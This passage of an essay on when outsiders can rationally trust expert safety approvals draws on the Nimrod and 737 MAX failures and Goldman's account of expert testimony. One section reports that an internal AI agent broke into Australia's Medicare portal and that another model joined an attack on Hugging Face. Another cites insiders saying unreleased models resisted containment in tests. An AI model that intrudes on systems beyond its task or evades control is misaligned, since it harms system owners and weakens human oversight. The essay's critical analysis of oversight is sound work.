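The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 spreads the duties more widely. A company that wants approval for a self-driving vehicle has to name an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Both have to supply safety information, and giving false information or withholding it can be a crime. The government has to publish safety principles and consult on them with organisations including those that represent road users. It also has to monitor how authorised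 vehicles perform, and it can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. In July 2026, Gardner wrote that the government had not yet developed secondary legislation and guidance on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring in use.

Both regimes require companies to write down their reasons and regulators to examine them. These duties cover most of the team Devitt describes, but passengers and bystanders play a much smaller part. They contribute evidence mainly through incident reports, after something has gone wrong, or through groups that speak for them. No rule described here guarantees that an ambulance driver would see the shuttle's safety case before the service starts, so the town would have to choose to show it to her.

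## How expert teams fail, and how an outsider can judge them

A passenger who will never read the shuttle's safety case may trust the shuttle because a team of experts approved it. She needs a reason to trust the team. If her reason is that a regulator checked the team's work, she needs a reason to trust the regulator, and so on. This regress, as philosophers call it, could continue forever or go round in a circle, with the regulator relying on the company's figures and the company citing the regulator's approval. If it stops at somebody she trusts for no reason, her explicit trust in the shuttle rests on implicit trust in a stranger.

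Devitt answers that teams can prove themselves trustworthy in their own field. But teams with excellent reputations have approved aircraft that then killed people. Official investigations of two such failures show in detail who knew what, and why the knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, refuelled from a tanker over Helmand province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew had a fire warning. They couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the warning the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

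The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a very hot air duct. The manufacturers had installed the original duct in about 1969, connected more hot ducting to it in about 1979, and fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

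The aircraft's safety case should have caught the danger. BAE Systems, which had taken over from the original manufacturers, did the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

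BAE had listed the duct as hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's staff gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

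So the missing reason was that nobody had assessed a known fire hazard. BAE knew this and concealed it, but the other two organisations could have found out by reading BAE's reports. Each seems to have been reassured by the others' involvement, so all three approved a claim that none of them had checked.

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had other relevant knowledge. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped to draw up the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. In the chapter reproduced as UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, he criticised the failure to monitor trends in the leaks. The people who drew up the safety case hadn't asked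 for this knowledge, so nobody had to hide it from them.

Haddon-Cave thought the whole exercise suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment had existed for less than half of those years and the RAF had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had displaced safety as the priority.

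### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second. Both crews tried to counter it until they lost control.

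*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the main official account of how the aircraft came into service. It followed an 18-month investigation. Democratic staff wrote it, so its judgements about blame deserve some caution, but its account of the flights comes from the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigators.

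The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated part of its certification work to Boeing employees. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee found that this compromised the FAA's oversight and that Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would handle a malfunction in time.

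Boeing later redesigned MCAS to work at low speeds and to move the tail surface about four times as far each time it activated. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about this change. The committee found that even Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

Boeing had commercial reasons to say little about MCAS. It was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Drawing attention to a new function might have led regulators to require that training. People inside Boeing raised safety concerns about MCAS, but AirInsight (2020) reports the House committee's conclusion that the company dismissed them or dealt with them inadequately. The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf would have found it hard to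 pass such concerns on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the committee's five main factors, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment.

One more reason never reached the people who needed it. The day before the Indonesian crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft with a different crew. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the symptoms and told the others to cut the power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain then recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the action that had saved the flight, so the next crew had no record of the remedy. Perhaps he would have written more if he had known that MCAS existed.

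The Nimrod's checkers had access to the crucial information but didn't read it. The FAA often didn't receive crucial information because it depended on Boeing to send it. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, compliance wasn't a sufficient reason for a passenger to trust the aircraft.

### A late email to Canberra

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal agents, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, broke into a statistics portal while researching medical spending. The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of messages released in parliament. The delay that followed the breach had three parts (times are Australian).

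| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI's security team |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies |

During the first period, OpenAI had the evidence in its logs, but nobody there seems to have recognised it. The company came across the break-in while reviewing billions of earlier runs, after another of its models was involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then waited to finish its investigation so that it could send a detailed account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

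The email went to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours later, began to validate the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious with OpenAI, which accounted for 83 of the 92 days of delay.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. But the agency couldn't repair the weakness until it learned of it, and in the meantime somebody with worse intentions could have used it. An incomplete account of the security hole in August would have been more useful than a complete one in September, even though waiting for a complete account is sensible for a scientific paper.

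### Doubts inside AI companies

The company eventually told the people affected in the Medicare case, but outsiders know much less about its unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, because those models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

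An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back, even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. The Medicare break-in supports Anthropic's first point, since the agent responsible was internal.

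An outsider has some reason to take the employees' doubts seriously, because people who work for a company usually gain when it sells more, and these doubts run against that interest. But she can't check the credentials of anonymous sources, and she can't infer from two dozen people what share of the staff agrees with them. The employees may also have relied on the same few tests. The companies' replies are promises about future conduct and don't contradict the employees' account of the models. She can conclude that people who have seen the evidence seriously disagree, but she can't tell which side is right.

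### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman, whose theory of reliable processes Durán adapted for algorithms, considered a novice's position in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). His novice has to choose between two experts who disagree about something she can't assess herself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
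- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records.

A novice may not understand the arguments, but she can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other changes the subject. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of who knows more. It is weak evidence, because a confident speaker can look better than a hesitant one with a stronger case.

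Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about which experts to trust. He argues that she can sometimes tell whether an expert was right even if she couldn't have worked out the answer herself, because some claims become easy to check later. For example, she can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but she can see whether one happens on the predicted day. Similarly, the Austin school district could check Waymo's assurances about school buses against its own camera footage.

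### Does agreement among dependent experts count?

Goldman denied that having more experts agree is always better evidence. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement gives her no further evidence, because the follower would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. In general, given what the first expert has said, a second expert's agreement adds support only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

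Suppose an outsider is 80% sure that a safety case is sound before an independent adviser approves it. An adviser who reads carefully might approve 95% of sound cases and 30% of unsound ones. His approval should raise her confidence to

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.93.

If he approves everything without reading it, as QinetiQ did with BAE's work, her confidence should stay at 0.80. If she thinks there is an even chance that he read it, her confidence should rise to about 0.86.

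Other philosophers think Goldman gave dependent experts too little credit. David Coady replied that people who defer to an expert may have chosen well whom to follow, and if so, their agreement is some evidence that the expert is reliable. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that experts who rely on a common source can still check it for errors and withdraw their support if they find any. For example, a reviewer who starts from the manufacturer's conclusion might miss 80% of serious faults but never reject a sound case. Her approval would still be weak evidence, raising the outsider's confidence that the case is sound from 0.80 to 0.83.

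Lackey's point is compatible with Goldman's condition, since her watchful reviewer is more likely to agree when the manufacturer is right than when it is wrong. The practical disagreement is about how many real experts resemble the guru's followers. An outsider can learn something about this by asking when a reviewer last refused to sign and what happened next. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, warned of a "false comfort" in consensus and said he was a great believer in the awkward person at the back of the room.

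Approvals by different countries can also depend on one another. If twenty countries accept a driverless vehicle because one of them approved it, as the United Nations' 1958 agreement allows, a passenger has evidence of only one assessment. The other nineteen approvals add little evidence unless those countries would have objected to a bad assessment. Foreign regulators likewise relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX.

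### Which signs were visible beforehand?

Goldman's tests would have given a mixed picture of both aircraft.

| Kind of evidence | Nimrod | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and replies | The people best placed to object hadn't seen the safety case | Pilots couldn't question a function missing from their manual |
| Agreement | Three organisations, one of which hadn't read the reports | Boeing and the FAA, with Boeing employees doing some of the FAA's work |
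| Credentials | Very good | Very good |
| Interests | The manufacturer assessed its own aircraft for a ministry that was cutting costs | Boeing wanted to compete with Airbus and avoid extra training |
| Track record | 30 years of flying, but also fuel leaks and a burst duct | A long record for earlier 737s, then a crash in October 2018 |

Credentials were misleading in both cases. Conflicts of interest were easier to see, and anyone could have known that the FAA delegated work to manufacturers. But this was a weaker warning than it seems in hindsight. Manufacturers help to certify nearly every airliner, and most airliners are very safe, so their involvement does little to distinguish bad approvals from good ones. It is a reason to examine a particular approval more closely, not to reject it.

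The most revealing signs were facts about how the teams had worked. Someone with no engineering training could have asked BAE what share of the hazards were still open, and an honest answer would have been 40%. She could also have asked QinetiQ who had read the reports, and the crews at Kinloss whether they had seen the safety case. Unread reports and uninformed crews are much better evidence of a bad safety case than a conflict of interest is, because they are presumably much rarer among good safety cases. Unfortunately, only insiders could ask, since a member of the public would hardly have known that a Nimrod safety case existed.

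After the first 737 MAX crash, the public had an important warning sign. A nearly new aircraft had dived into the sea, and within weeks pilots learned that it had a function nobody had told them about. The FAA also had an internal analysis, described by the House committee, which estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public didn't see the estimate until December 2019.

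After the second crash, the regulators stopped agreeing. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. A passenger could learn more from those two days of disagreement than from the years of agreement before them, because the other regulators were now judging for themselves.

In the Medicare case, the Hugging Face attack was a visible sign that OpenAI's agents might have entered other systems. The company responded by searching its old logs, though it could also have warned governments that it was searching. When the break-in happened in June, there was no such sign, and only a log recorded it.

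### Accountability that an outsider can use

Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that institutions should aim to be trustworthy instead of trying to increase trust. More trust is no improvement if it goes to people who don't deserve it. She criticized accountability systems that rely on targets and paperwork, because they encourage professionals to satisfy the system and neglect their real work. She preferred what she called intelligent accountability, in which independent people with enough time and experience examine the work and report on it in terms that others can assess.

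The Nimrod safety case illustrates her complaint. It existed because of regulations meant to make the ministry accountable, but it became what Haddon-Cave called a "paperwork" exercise. He found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was any good. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard the same complaint about railways. His remedies included renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that their authors would stop assuming safety, and giving front-line crews a major role in writing them.

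O'Neill has also suggested that people can give evidence of their trustworthiness by making themselves vulnerable to those who rely on them. A shop that promises to take back unwanted goods does this, since it loses money if the goods are poor. An operator of driverless shuttles could do the same by letting an outside body stop the service and by agreeing in advance to pay for any harm. This is good evidence that the operator believes its own claims, but weaker evidence that they are true, because an operator that has overlooked a fault would make the same offer in good faith.

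Few members of the public will examine any of this themselves. Bran Knowles and John Richards, in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), argue that they shouldn't have to. Research on trust in AI had mostly considered people who knowingly use a particular system, but AI also affects people who never chose it and may not know it is there. Knowles and Richards think the public trusts or distrusts AI as a whole, depending on whether institutions seem to control it. They trace public distrust to the lack of a developed system of regulation, with clear rules, outside auditors and the means of enforcement. They consider companies' documents about their models important, but think these should be written mainly for auditors who can use them to find faults.

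This account of public trust is more realistic than one in which passengers compare experts' arguments. But Nickel points out that governments have partly handed oversight back to the organisations they oversee, and that people may respond to such an impersonal system by looking for a person to trust, such as a famous founder. Someone who trusts an AI company because its chief executive speaks frankly about danger is in much the same position as the passenger who liked the taxi's voice.

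The 737 MAX is the obvious objection to Knowles and Richards. Aviation had everything they recommend, and the public trusted it, but the regulator had come to depend on the company it regulated. They can answer that the system they ask for must visibly work, not merely exist. That is fair, but it means somebody has to watch the regulator. An outsider can look for cases where the regulator found a fault that the company had missed or denied, forced a change and published the result. NHTSA's investigations of Waymo are evidence of this kind. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and a useful test of it will be how quickly the next company to suffer a break-in reports it.

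### Where the regress ends

The regress is serious only if every reason for trusting a team is somebody else's word. In the school bus case, anyone who watched the district's footage could compare it with what Waymo had said. Recognising the eclipse, the first MAX crash or the number of open hazards also takes no special knowledge and doesn't depend on the opinion of the team being judged.

Written reasons can create more stopping places of this kind. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper on delegating work to AI agents, Lumbroso (2026) argues that relying on a bare approval means trusting everyone who passed it on, whereas people at any stage can examine a recorded reason. He proposes that each important decision should be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. For example, a regulator might write, "We approved the shuttle because it stopped for all 400 test pedestrians,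 and would have refused if it had failed to stop for one." Unlike "We approved the shuttle", this gives an outsider a claim that could be shown to be false. She may not be able to inspect the test data herself, but a journalist, a rival company or another regulator can.

Even here she relies on other people, since she has to believe that the footage is genuine and that newspapers reported it correctly. Reid would say she is entitled to believe this unless she has reason to doubt it, and his view seems right for reports of this sort. Many people with different interests saw the footage or could ask to, Waymo could have disputed it, and none of them needed rare expertise. In favourable cases, then, the regress ends with ordinary observation and testimony that many people are able and willing to contradict. Trust supported in this way is still fallible, but most of our other beliefs have no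 firmer support.

In unfavourable cases the chain stops before it reaches anything an outsider can use. The Nimrod's crews had no way to discover that QinetiQ hadn't read the reports. The companies with the strongest unreleased AI models hold the test results, employ most of the people who can interpret them, and decide what to publish. An outsider will lack the reasons that rational trust requires until independent inspectors can see the evidence and are free to publish what they find. She can decline to trust those models without claiming that they are dangerous.
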